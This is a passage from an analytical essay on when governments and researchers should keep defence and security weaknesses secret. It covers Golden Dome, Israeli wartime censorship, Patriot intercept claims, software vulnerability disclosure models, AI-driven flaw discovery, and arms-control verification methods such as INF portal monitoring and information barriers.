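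Guetlein says he discloses little because "the intelligence threat is so high". Ten members of Congress who oppose Golden Dome quoted this in their *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on the Golden Dome program* (2026), published by Representative Don Beyer's office. They accepted that the Pentagon might withhold design details and the performance of certain systems, but saw no good reason to hide the shield's mission or the number of interceptors.

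That number greatly affects the budget. In the CBO's version, interceptors in orbit could engage an attack of ten missiles. Five times as many interceptors would cost $3 trillion, about four times as much, so the original constellation would cost about $750 billion. The larger one could engage 50 missiles if capacity grew in proportion to the number of interceptors. Legislators cannot judge whether the price is reasonable unless they know which constellation they are buying.

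How useful the number is to an attacker depends on the size of his arsenal. Russia and China can each launch hundreds of long-range missiles, so either version would fail against a full attack by them. A country with 30 missiles could beat the smaller version but not the larger, so it would benefit from knowing the number. Secrecy therefore makes some sense against a small nuclear power, but it does little to protect the United States from the two countries that worry it most. It may even provoke them, because Trump has promised a shield that will end the missile threat forever, and without a published limit, cautious planners in Moscow and Beijing have reason to prepare for something close to that.

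Secrecy only partly explains Congress's ignorance. Members have heard more in private, and at a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in April one senator mentioned conversations with Guetlein in classified settings. Some of the answers may not exist yet, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a design is secret or unfinished. Guetlein told a House hearing that he would not produce space-based interceptors for hitting missiles during launch if they proved unaffordable, as Aspen Pflughoeft recounts in the magazine Aerospace America.

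### Missile impacts in Israel

During the 12-day war of June 2025, Iranian missiles got through Israel's air defences and killed 28 people. Anyone broadcasting from an impact site needed written permission from the military censor, who was strictest near bases and oil refineries, according to Al Arabiya's *Iran strikes damage hard to assess under Israeli military censorship* (2025). The Jerusalem Post reported that an order by the chief censor also covered social media, blogs, chats and material published abroad.

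Israel tightened the rules again when it and the United States fought Iran in 2026. Asia Pacific Report's *How Israel is censoring damage reporting about the war on Iran* describes a ban on publishing the exact location of an impact, or pictures of damage that might reveal it. The chief censor, Netanel Kula, said the aim was to prevent "assistance to the enemy during wartime". The censor also barred journalists from showing where interceptor launchers stood, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

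Outsiders still found many of the 2025 missile impacts. France 24's Observers team compared amateur and professional images and located 36, of which 28 were on civilian sites, four on military targets, three on energy infrastructure and one on a university. Researchers at Oregon State University used satellite radar data, which requires no pictures from the ground, and found signs that six missiles had hit five military sites, including Tel Nof air base. The Telegraph published the finding on 5 July, and Al Mayadeen's *'Israel' Concealed Damage Inflicted by Iran in War, Report Finds* (2025) summarised it. Al Mayadeen is a Lebanese channel hostile to Israel, so its claim that Israel had concealed the damage needs more caution than the satellite data.

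The censorship may still have been useful despite these discoveries. The Telegraph published its report after the war, when Iran could no longer use it to adjust the next night's aim. Satellite data may also show that a building is damaged but not what was inside or whether the base still works. Iran may have had faster sources of its own, but a live broadcast would have given it the location within minutes, free of charge.

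The argument for secrecy is much weaker for impacts that everyone nearby has seen, and weaker still once the fighting stops. By then the censorship rules mainly keep Israelis from judging how well their defences protected the bases they pay for. A government that censors failures but announces successful interceptions will also make its defence look better than it is.

### How many Scuds did the Patriot stop?

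The Gulf War was the first combat use of a missile defence, and television viewers saw Patriots apparently destroying Scuds night after night. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* recalls that the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, once put the record at 33 out of 33, and that President George H. W. Bush said 41 out of 42. After the war, the army's figure for the success rate fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% that May and 59% in April 1992.

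Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started the public dispute with data on damage in Israel. *Placebo Defense* (Mitchell, 2000) reports that the number of damaged apartments tripled after the Patriots arrived, and injuries per Scud attack rose by almost half. Sullivan and his co-authors, a panel set up by the American Physical Society, thought the increase too small to be statistically significant, but a defence that stopped 96% of the Scuds should have reduced the damage sharply.

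Postol and his colleague George Lewis then studied news videos frame by frame. A Scud travelling at 2 km a second moves about 70 m between frames, but a Patriot's warhead had to explode within 5 to 10 m to destroy it, so a video could prove a miss but never a hit. Postol and Lewis measured how far the Scud was from the Patriot's fireball in the first frame that showed one. They counted a clear miss only if this distance was at least three times what the Scud moved between frames, or about 210 m. The Scud could have moved up to about 70 m since the explosion, so the Patriot had missed by at least about 140 m.

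They scored 27 to 29 engagements, a range because two of the videos may have shown the same Scuds as others, and found that no warheads were destroyed. The army's 59% success rate implied only 18 failures in all 44 engagements, so the two scores cannot both be right.

Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, who were on the same side of the dispute as the Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, objected that only four of the 29 failures depended mainly on the clear-miss test. Extensive damage on the ground was the main evidence for another eight. Sullivan's panel rejected most of the technical objections to the videos, although it did not measure the tapes itself. One member doubted that the bright object in the videos was always the warhead.

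The GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) checked the army's evidence that Patriots had destroyed Scud warheads. The army had high confidence that they had done so in about 11 engagements, a quarter of the total. The GAO found strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for only about four of these, or 9% of all engagements. For the rest, the army relied on weaker signs, such as computer records showing that a Patriot had come close. Those records could show a kill even when the Patriot exploded at six times the required distance.

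The GAO concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to calculate a success rate, so the 9% is not one. One reason was that Patriot units did not normally run recorders, which the army apparently feared might cause malfunctions. Moshe Arens, Israel's wartime defence minister, later said that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

#### What secrecy did to the argument

Secrecy did not create the army's inflated figures. The House committee blamed the confusion of war, misleading computer signals and poor searches for damage. It thought that Bush and Schwarzkopf probably did not know their claims were false. One of the army's main sources was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls. Davis found that it included reports from some operators who said they had destroyed more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

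But secrecy made the figures harder to correct. The army's studies were still classified in 1999, so Sullivan's panel could not compare the army's scores for individual Scuds with Postol's. In 1994 the American Physical Society had offered to study the classified data and the videos together, but the Pentagon declined, saying another review would add little. Mitchell also describes attempts to classify Postol's article after it was published. Yet according to Sullivan and his co-authors, nobody in the dispute, including the army, ever claimed to need a closed session to explain their findings.

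The Patriot's reputation helped justify more money for missile defence, and Raytheon sold $2.4 billion worth of Patriots abroad. The committee worried most that soldiers might rely on a battery to stop nearly every missile when it could miss nearly all of them.

The army told the committee that it had collected data as well as it could in a war and that, even without scientific proof, the Patriot had given "a miracle performance". The Patriot's supporters also argued that Israelis who felt protected put less pressure on their government to attack Iraq, which could have split the coalition of Arab and Western states. Postol himself thought there had been a good argument for hiding the Patriot's failure during the war. That argument no longer applied once the fighting ended, and it cannot justify refusing an independent review three years later.

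### What an able adversary could find out anyway

Greaves, Guetlein and Kula all gave the same basic reason for secrecy, that an enemy would use the information. They could add that a rival's own estimates may be late or wrong, and that official figures would remove his doubts. This is a fair point, because in the earlier example of two sites, a rival who was 70% sure which site was weaker would not attack, but would do so if his guess were confirmed. The table gives a judgement of how much doubt secrecy can preserve against a state with satellites, spies and skilled engineers.

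| Fact | Could an able adversary learn it anyway? | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed radars and launchers | Yes, from satellite images | Weak |
| Mobile launchers | Sometimes, but they may have moved | Strong |
| Test dates | Yes, from safety warnings | Weak |
| Decoys used in tests, and how sensors coped | Only with difficulty | Strong |
| Total interceptors | Roughly, from budgets and deliveries | Moderate, and stronger as stocks run low in a war |
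| Missile impacts | Often, after some delay | Strong for a few days, then weak |
| Overall success rate in a war | Roughly, from launches and visible damage | Weak once the war is over |

Governments sometimes keep hiding fixed sites out of habit. Israel's official map covers its military bases with invented farms and deserts, although anyone can see the bases on Google Earth, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Israel's Official Map Replaces Military Bases with Fake Farms and Deserts* points out. A radar also reveals its position whenever it transmits, and a rival can detect the signal from outside the country.

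Secrecy may protect more against weaker adversaries. An armed group with rockets but no satellites may depend on news reports for facts that Russia or China could collect in a day. Commercial satellite images have narrowed this difference, but buying and interpreting them still takes time.

Legislators can do without most of the sensitive facts in the table. They need to know whether tests succeed and how large an attack a system can stop, but not which balloon fooled which sensor. The Pentagon's operational testers, DOT&E, made this distinction in their account of the Patriot for fiscal 2019. They reported that a test had found weaknesses in its cybersecurity but kept the details for a classified report. They also disclosed that the army had failed to test the radar's cybersecurity at all, which gave hackers a hint but also put pressure on the army to run the test.

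## What does the dispute over publishing software flaws show?

Computer security provides far more evidence about disclosure than missile defence does, because attackers probe software every day and researchers publish tens of thousands of flaws a year. Researchers, software companies and governments have argued for decades about who should learn of a flaw and when. Most security researchers now think a defender can safely publish how a system works. They agree less about how to handle a particular flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

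### What has to stay secret

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy stole the system. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users choose and can change, should have to be secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used".

Modern encryption meets this standard. A common type of key has 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different keys. A computer that tried a trillion keys every second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all, so an enemy gains almost nothing by knowing the design. Users can replace a stolen key in seconds, but replacing a secret design would take much longer, and they might never find out that an enemy had it.

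Hall and colleagues accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to making secrecy the main protection, because it gives the owner false confidence and keeps out people who might notice mistakes. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that publishing a program's code helps only if people study it and the developers promptly fix the flaws those people find.

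Physical defences have something like keys too. The state that chose each night which three of its ten sites to defend had 120 arrangements to pick from. But this is a tiny key, and a rival who picks a site at random still has a 70% chance of finding it undefended. A valley that the radar doesn't cover is part of the design, and the state can't change it overnight. By Kerckhoffs's standard, the state's air-defence network should work even against a neighbour who knows about the valley, but few real defences are that good.

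The principle is also no argument for publishing an unrepaired flaw, because a flaw report shows readers a mistake that they would otherwise have to find in the design themselves.

### How researchers report a flaw

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could repair it. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds one reports it privately to the software's maker. Finders who can't reach the maker, or whose flaw is shared by many products, can go through an intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh. The maker reproduces the flaw, works out which versions have it, and writes and tests a repair, called a patch. On an agreed date, the maker releases the patch with a notice listing what users should update. The finder publishes the details then or some weeks later.

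The finder usually sets a deadline so that the maker can't put off acting on the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The main alternative is full disclosure, which means telling everyone at once. Users can then protect themselves immediately, for example by switching off the software, but attackers get the details before there is a patch.

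Even a vague warning can help an attacker. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart studied zero-days for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and interviewed people who write exploits, the programs that take advantage of flaws. An experienced developer may be able to find a flaw just from hearing which piece of code contains it. Once somebody publishes one flaw, many others search the same code for more.

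Since July 2025 Project Zero has named the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding the technical details. The risk of this policy probably depends on the product's size. An attacker learns very little from the name of an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code, but might learn most of what he needs from the name of a small library. A state that admitted to "a weakness in the northern radar" would face the same problem.

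### The interval after a patch

Releasing a patch protects users only after they install it, but it also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, the fix sometimes appears weeks before the official notice, so attackers who watch the code get a head start.

Many users are slow to install patches. Ablon and Bogart cite research showing that the Conficker worm still infected nearly a million machines six years after a patch was available. They also found that developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a newly found flaw into a working exploit. An attacker who starts from a patch may need more or less time, but 22 days is a useful example.

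Suppose that every 30 days, or every five days with automatic updates, half of the remaining unpatched machines install the patch. The table shows how many machines would still be exposed when the exploit was ready.

| Time for half the remaining machines to install the patch | Exposed if an exploit takes 22 days | Exposed if an exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 98% |
| 5 days | 5% | 87% |

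Automatic updates nearly solve the problem when exploits take three weeks to write. They help much less when attackers need only a day.

Attackers now often exploit flaws before they are patched. The security company VulnCheck found that nearly a third of the flaws it newly recorded as exploited in the first half of 2025 had been used on or before the day they were published. This figure covers only flaws known to have been exploited, which are a small share of all those published. If attackers were already using a flaw, the notice did not tip them off, and users needed to hear about it, so the figure is limited evidence against publication.

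### Does publicity speed up repairs?

Supporters of publication argue that makers neglect flaws their customers don't know about. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested this by comparing how long makers took to release patches for published and unpublished flaws. They found that at any given moment, a maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public.

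This is a large effect, but nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, so the comparison needs care. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the team's figures for 2001 to 2003 without adjusting for differences between the flaws, and the plot seems to contradict the popular belief that publicity brings faster patches. This may be because researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers hurry to repair those. The Arora team's result therefore depends on how well its statistical model adjusted for such differences. The data are also more than 20 years old, and large software companies have since built teams to handle reports.

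Publishing a working exploit is riskier than publishing a description. Earlier research that Rescorla, a security engineer, cites found few break-ins when attackers had only a description, and far more once they had tools. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 exploited flaws and concluded that releasing exploit code before a patch gives criminals a head start. They also found that it did not make companies treat the problem as more urgent. Kenna sold products for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it had a commercial interest in the subject, but the finding is plausible because a company can't install a patch that doesn't exist.

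The evidence therefore favours reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker, with a deadline after which it is made public. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and attackers usually have to wait for the patch to learn about the flaw.

### Is it better to report a flaw or keep quiet?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla questions the assumption in coordinated disclosure that flaws should be repaired. A flaw that a well-meaning researcher finds and keeps secret does no harm unless an attacker also finds it. But if the researcher reports it, the patch and the notice reveal it to every attacker while many machines are still exposed.

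Rescorla compares the two choices with a simple model. Let *C*<sub>pub</sub> be the damage attackers do after a flaw becomes public, and *C*<sub>priv</sub> the damage they do while only a few of them know about it. Reporting the flaw leads to damage of *C*<sub>pub</sub>. Keeping quiet leads to no damage if nobody else finds it, and to *C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub> if an attacker does. If *p* is the probability that an attacker finds it, reporting reduces the expected damage when

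*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

Much depends on *p*, and Rescorla had little direct evidence about it. When a critic said in an online discussion that researchers tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study.

#### How often others find the same flaw

RAND later obtained rare data from a private group of exploit developers, which it code-named BUSBY. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

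They then asked what share of a stockpile outsiders would find and publish over a given period. The median was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.76% over a year and 40% over the full 14 years. So people who disagree about whether outsiders often find the same flaws may both be quoting the data correctly, but for different periods.

*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) found higher rates of rediscovery. Of the more than 2,600 flaws it examined, 12.7% were found independently more than once. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. For those two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original flaw's disclosure.

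The studies looked at different kinds of flaws, so they don't really contradict each other. BUSBY chose flaws that it could exploit and kept them secret, while the other dataset consists of flaws that people reported. Public bug hunters often use automatic tools that feed a program random input, so they tend to find the same bugs as each other and may miss those that take patient reading of the code to find.

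With public damage set at 100, the table shows how large the private damage would have to be for reporting a flaw to be worthwhile in Rescorla's model.

| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw | Taken from | Private damage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76% | Ablon and Bogart, one year | More than 1,636 |
| 12.7% | *Vulnerability Rediscovery*, all products | More than 687 |
| 21.9% | *Vulnerability Rediscovery*, Android | More than 357 |
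| 40% | Ablon and Bogart, 14 years | More than 150 |

These figures make keeping quiet look sensible, especially for a flaw in software that will soon be obsolete. They even slightly overstate the case for reporting, because they count every rediscovery as an attacker's, while many people who rediscover a flaw will report it.

But the model's main weakness is that it treats public damage as fixed. In the earlier example, faster patching cut the share of exposed machines from 60% to 5%. If damage is proportional to exposure, faster patching also cuts public damage from 100 to about 8. At a 12.7% chance of rediscovery, reporting is then worthwhile if private damage exceeds about 55, instead of 687. The speed of repair matters at least as much as the chance that somebody else finds the flaw.

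### Do the flaws run out?

Reporting flaws would also have a lasting benefit if it left fewer for attackers to find. Rescorla tested this with a standard model of software reliability. If a program starts with *N* flaws, and people find each one at rate *b*, the number they find per year at time *t* is

*N* × *b* × *e*<sup>−*bt*</sup>.

If a program has 1,000 flaws and people find and fix about a tenth of the remaining ones each year, they would find about 100 a year at first and about 50 a year after seven years. If the number found each year didn't fall, the program would have so many flaws that fixing them made no visible difference.

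Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate over long periods. He concluded that he had no reason to believe disclosure reduces the total cost of break-ins. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, went further. It described the supply of flaws as practically inexhaustible and estimated that commercial software has about one serious security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a program of 30 million lines has 10,000 such bugs, and repairing 100 in a year removes only 1% of them.

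But failing to detect a decline doesn't show that there was none. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter followed the OpenBSD operating system, whose developers put unusual emphasis on security, through 15 versions over seven and a half years. They separated old code from new because a growing program can gain new flaws as fast as its developers remove old ones. They found that 62% of the reported flaws had been there when the study began, and strong statistical evidence that people reported these older flaws less often over time.

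The decline was slow. Ozment had predicted in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) that it would start sooner and go faster. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure, although the developers were not necessarily writing safer code.

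A falling number of reports might also mean that people have stopped looking. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people repairing flaws in Mozilla software rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. Before 2014, few flaws were reported in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relies on, mostly because few people were checking. That year researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could leak private keys. Developers then gave the project much more attention, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 flaws.

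Repairs probably do use up the flaws in stable code that people keep examining. There is much less reason to expect this in a large program that changes every month, or in one that nobody maintains. Ablon and Bogart call flaws in unmaintained programs "immortal", because the maker no longer issues patches.

### Governments that keep flaws

Spy agencies look for zero-days because they can use them to break into a rival's computers. They lose that ability if they report a flaw, but keeping it secret leaves their own citizens exposed, since rival countries use much of the same software.

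#### The American process

The United States uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies find. An agency submits a flaw to a board of officials from across the government, which weighs the flaw's value for intelligence and police work against the risk to users. Under rules the White House published in 2017, the board is supposed to favour disclosure and to reconsider each year any flaw it keeps secret.

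Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if flaws last long enough and others rarely find them, a board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose one from the National Security Agency's (NSA) stockpile. Ablon and Bogart's figures seem to support keeping flaws secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest two explanations for why others rarely find the same flaws. Flaws may be so common that repairing one barely slows an attacker, or so hard to find that an attacker is unlikely to come across the same one. Either would weaken the case for disclosure.

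However, the study compared one private stockpile with publicly disclosed flaws, whereas the government needs to know how far its stockpile overlaps with those of rival spy agencies. Ablon and Bogart think the overlap between secret stockpiles could be higher than the overlap they measured, because the agencies use similar methods, or lower, because each agency needs only a few flaws in any one target. Their data also came from a single source, which had removed some exploits because of continuing operations.

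A rival can also learn about a flaw through theft. The NSA knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret, but in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit for it. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many users hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the exploit to lock more than 200,000 computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. A board that considered only whether a rival might discover a flaw independently would underestimate the risk of keeping it secret.

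The US government says it disclosed 39 software flaws in 2023, including ten it had earlier decided to keep secret. This shows that it sometimes discloses flaws, but it has not said how many it still holds, so a rival can't tell whether the 39 were most of the American stockpile or a small part of it.

#### China's reporting rule

China's rule, in force since September 2021, gives the government early knowledge of flaws that others find. Companies that sell network products in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule also restricts publication before a patch is ready and bars people from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

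Late in 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that a vast number of companies used. He followed the practice of coordinated disclosure and reported it to the American foundation that maintained the program. China's industry ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

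A central list of flaws can help a government warn hospitals and power companies. It can also let spies know about a flaw several weeks before most of its potential victims do, because a software maker can rarely write and test a good patch in 48 hours. Western researchers suspect that China's intelligence services use the reports this way, but the text of the rule doesn't show whether they do. The American process raises a similar suspicion because the NSA helps decide which flaws to disclose.

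In both countries, a government may keep a flaw secret to preserve a weapon rather than to protect a defence. A missile-defence agency that hides a gap in its own radar has a better reason for secrecy, because it gains nothing from the gap. The two governments could promise each other to report every zero-day they found, but neither could check that the other was complying, because an inspector can't count the flaws a spy agency knows about.

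### AI that finds flaws in bulk

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. One of them had gone unnoticed in OpenBSD for 27 years, including nearly all the years that researchers were measuring OpenBSD's improvement. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to large technology companies and maintainers of important open-source software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI has likewise reserved the fullest hacking abilities of some of its models for defenders it has vetted.

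These AI models make it riskier to keep a flaw secret, because attackers and defenders who use similar models on the same code are more likely to find the same flaws. At a 50% chance of rediscovery, reporting is worthwhile in Rescorla's model as soon as private damage exceeds public damage, a much lower threshold than any in the table above. Governments that stockpile flaws should worry about this too, since the figures from 2002 to 2016 come from a period when people did most of the searching.

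The models also make releasing a patch riskier. A model that can compare the old and patched versions of a program and write an exploit might cut the attacker's work from weeks to a day. In the earlier example, this would leave 87% of machines exposed even with fast automatic updates. Defenders gain from finding flaws with AI only if they can also test and install patches much faster.

Maintainers can repair only so many flaws at a time. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws in a program whose maintainers can repair ten a week. After the usual 90 days they will have fixed about 130, and a researcher who kept to the deadline would publish the other 870 unrepaired. When Anthropic announced its results, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. A deadline that works for one flaw makes little sense for thousands, but without any deadline maintainers could ignore the reports. A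 researcher could instead hold back the less serious flaws and release them only as fast as the maintainers can repair them.

Restricting access to the model doesn't remove any flaws, but it gives defenders time to fix them, as long as attackers lack a comparable model and none of the chosen defenders leaks what it finds. Small companies and public hospitals still have to wait for patches. So do rival states, which get repairs for software they share with the chosen companies but no help with their own. A Chinese official might reasonably see a program that protects American banks as also giving American companies the means to break into Chinese networks. Weaknesses in the AI tools themselves would also put defenders at risk.

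### When does disclosure help?

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) argues that the security researchers' saying "there is no security through obscurity" and the soldiers' saying "loose lips sink ships" can each be right in different circumstances. He sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders. The table applies his labels to the cases discussed here.

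| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the position of a large fixed radar | Open source: the design of a good cipher |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: a valley the radar can't see into | Information sharing: an unrepaired flaw in widely used software |

In the last case, the discloser wants to reach defenders without reaching attackers. Coordinated disclosure tries to do this by telling the software's maker about the flaw first, and restricting access to AI models does something similar on a larger scale.

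Swire thinks secrecy works best against a first attack. It works badly when attackers can easily try again and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls, popular programs and encryption. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights a variable in Swire's draft for how much an attacker learns from each attack. A hacker can test his own copy of a program a million times without anyone noticing. A pilot who tests an air defence risks his life and shows the other side what he is doing, although cheap drones narrow this difference.

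The security researcher Aitel (2004) rejected Swire's view that there is no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. He pointed out that people notice when somebody steals a chair but may not notice when somebody breaks into their computer. This matters for disclosure because the owner of a hacked system may still think something is secret when his enemy already knows it. The difference doesn't refute Swire's conditions, which can account for it by treating undetected attacks as ones that demand little of the attacker.

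Swire argues that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many independent users, when nobody can warn only the friendly ones, and when no commander can order them all to install a fix. A company that sells to a billion strangers meets all three conditions, but an air force meets none, because it knows who its crews are and can send them a secret order.

A secret warning can fail if it leaves out details that its recipients need. In 1991 the Patriot missile system's computer measured time slightly wrongly, and the error grew the longer the system ran without a restart. After 100 hours it was about a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre, so the radar looked in the wrong place. Israeli users warned the Americans on 11 February. According to the GAO, a later message told crews to avoid very long running times but didn't say how long was too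 long. Keeping the flaw secret from Iraq was sensible, but the army's own crews needed that detail. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

That flaw was in software, so one correction could repair every battery. The state with the hidden valley instead has to choose a site for another radar, buy and build the radar, and train a crew, which may take years. In Rescorla's terms, the public damage from disclosure lasts until that work is finished, because the neighbour can exploit the gap until then.

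The recipients also differ. A researcher who reports a software flaw tells the maker about a problem it didn't know of and can fix, whereas the air force usually knows about its valley already. A repair to shared software also protects rivals, but the neighbour gains nothing when the air force closes its gap, because his own defences don't have the same one.

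## Can a state prove something about its defences without revealing the gaps?

The United States and the Soviet Union partly solved this problem during the Cold War, although they were inspecting offensive missiles. The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Because these missiles travelled on mobile launchers and could move at night, satellites could not reliably track them, so each side needed inspectors on the other's territory.

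In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, which would have opened almost any missile-related site. According to Coe and Vaynman, both sides came to see this as dangerous. The Soviet Union expected the inspectors to study its permitted weapons as well. American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could learn about their stealth technology, radars and industrial processes, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. From 1986 the United States worked on a plan that limited where inspectors could go and gave them instruments for answering a few narrow questions.

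### Telling two missiles apart

The hardest place to check was Votkinsk, a factory in the Urals that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-25's second stage was slightly longer, at 3.07 m compared with 2.87 m for the SS-20.

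According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 American inspectors could watch the factory's gates around the clock for as long as 13 years. They patrolled the perimeter but could not go inside. Eight times a year they could choose a canister at random and have the Soviets open it. The Federation writes that CargoScan, an X-ray machine that arrived later, measured the length and diameter of the second stage through the canister. Coe and Vaynman credit the Americans with the idea of using a sensor, but the Federation writes that Soviet negotiators proposed it.

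The Soviet Union planned to put SS-25s in bases that had held SS-20s, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the treaty let inspectors measure the neutrons coming out of a closed canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, a team took benchmark readings from both missiles, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. If a later reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile passed. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random to look inside, regardless of the readings.

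Three similar warheads should give off about three times as many neutrons as one, so the inspectors needed only a rough count to tell three from one. The rough count also protected the host, because it reveals little about how a warhead works. Both sides recorded the data together, so neither had to accept the other's figures.

CargoScan caused more trouble because an X-ray machine can show much more than a missile's length and diameter. In February 1990 the Americans declared it ready, but the Soviets would not let it scan their missiles. They wanted to be sure it photographed no more of the missile than it needed to establish the dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). They also questioned how the Americans would store the data on magnetic tape. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The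 Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets feared the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel.

One missile sat at the gate from 1 to 9 March. The Soviets then opened its canister so the Americans could look inside, and sent it and two other missiles away without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested. According to the Federation of American Scientists, experts from both countries spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes to the scanner and its operating procedures. The scanner was scanning missiles by the end of March.

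Being able to open a canister as a fallback probably helped, because it let the Americans check the first missile while the argument continued. The treaty survived the dispute, and the two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles under it, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

These inspections worked because the facts that identified a banned missile had little other military value. Knowing the length of an SS-25's second stage would not help anyone shoot it down. The same is true of the range and fixed mounts of the anti-aircraft missiles in the earlier example, which also have little other military value.

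### Managed access and information barriers

An inspector who comes to check a fixed mount will see other things too. Under managed access, the host lets inspectors into a sensitive place but controls what they can see. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows a host to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. The host must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way.

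The crew of an air-defence battery could cover the radar and close the control cabin while inspectors examined the launcher's mount. This would prove to the inspectors that the launcher could not move, while hiding which way the radar faced. The neighbour would have to trust that nothing important was under the covers, and the host would have to trust the inspectors not to carry hidden sensors.

Random selection makes large violations hard to hide, but it works less well for finding a small but important secret. If inspectors can enter five of 20 rooms, they have a 25% chance of finding something that occupies one room and a 72% chance of finding something spread across four.

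An information barrier is a machine that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only a simple result, such as "valid" or "invalid". In March 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) used a similar approach at a former Swiss military site. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes an imaginary treaty that required states to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain military bases. Inspectors had to confirm that the objects they examined were not nuclear. According to *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023), their instruments gave as little output as possible, stored no data and displayed no spectra, which show how much radiation an object emits at each energy and can reveal what it is made of.

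Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, so the exercise tested the procedures without putting a real secret at risk. But in practice, states have accepted simple measurements for this purpose. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors under the New START treaty used neutron detectors first developed for the INF Treaty to confirm that objects were not nuclear.

It is difficult to decide who should build an information barrier. The host may fear that a machine built by the inspectors secretly records the full measurement, while the inspectors may fear that a machine built by the host always displays "valid". *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) says that these risks of snooping and tampering have made it difficult to build a barrier both sides trust.

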